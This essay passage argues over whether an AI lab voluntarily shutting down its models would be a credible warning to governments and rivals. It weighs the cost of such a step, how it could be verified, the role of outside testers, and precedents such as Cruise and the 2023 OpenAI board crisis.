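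### Would it be an alarm?

The opposite argument starts from how easily people dismissed Anthropic's warning in June. The company had filed for its listing three days before the warning and launched Fable 5 five days after it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that Anthropic wanted government intervention to protect its own position. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Altman had earlier described Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". These critics could be wrong about the motive, but they have no reason to change their minds when a company gives up nothing by issuing a warning.

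A shutdown would be credible evidence that a company believes its models are dangerous. A company that secretly thought they were safe would have reason to shut down for 90 days only if it expected the good publicity to be worth more than $16.6 billion. By contrast, Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay, so a cynic can easily attribute that decision to self-interest. A shutdown is also easy to check. Fudan University points out that a company can claim to have slowed down while it goes on training in a private data centre, but anybody can see whether Claude answers. The check would not cover internal research, so it would prove only that the company had given up sales.

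It is much harder to say whether governments and competitors would then act, and the cases are discouraging. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed training pauses in the summer of 2026, but each was responding to incidents with its own models, so neither clearly followed the other's example. President Trump declined to slow AI development even after the heads of the leading labs had called for a slowdown. Giansiracusa predicted in June that Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk's endorsement of a slowdown in September is some evidence against that, but endorsing a slowdown is very different from halting a training run.

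These steps were all inexpensive or partial, so they can't refute an argument about an expensive one. Cruise's stop was expensive, and Waymo kept operating. But regulators had forced Cruise to stop in California, and its problems seemed specific to Cruise. Nobody had reason to think that Waymo's cars would also drag a pedestrian or that Waymo would also mislead officials about it. An AI company that shut down would therefore have to show that its rivals' models had the same fault to persuade them to stop too.

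A lab that shut down completely would also have to explain why. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid". Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had taken a drastic step at great risk to the company, but it persuaded almost nobody because it gave no evidence. A lab that switched off its models with a vague statement about safety could expect the same suspicion. People might reasonably guess that the product was broken or that the company had run out of money.

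A shutdown would be more convincing if outside testers, such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce the dangerous behaviour and look for it in competitors' models. But a full description of what the model can do might help someone less cautious build another. The testers would also need time, so some of their work would have to happen before the shutdown, while the model was still in use.

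Anthropic's Amodei wrote in November that he believes AI can be built safely, but added, in a remark the Associated Press quoted, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Because he calls a pause undesirable in any other circumstances, a shutdown by Anthropic would be more persuasive than one by a company that had always campaigned for it. But the condition is so demanding that Anthropic might not meet it until its rivals were months from the same danger, which would leave governments little time to respond.

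The length of the shutdown affects both arguments. If Anthropic announced that it would return after 90 days, more customers would wait, and it could pay its bills from savings. The sacrifice would still be large enough to take seriously. But if the company believed its models were too dangerous to run, it could not honestly promise to switch them back on by a certain date. It could promise to return when outside testers agreed that it had fixed the problem, but customers would not know how long to wait and would probably look for another supplier.
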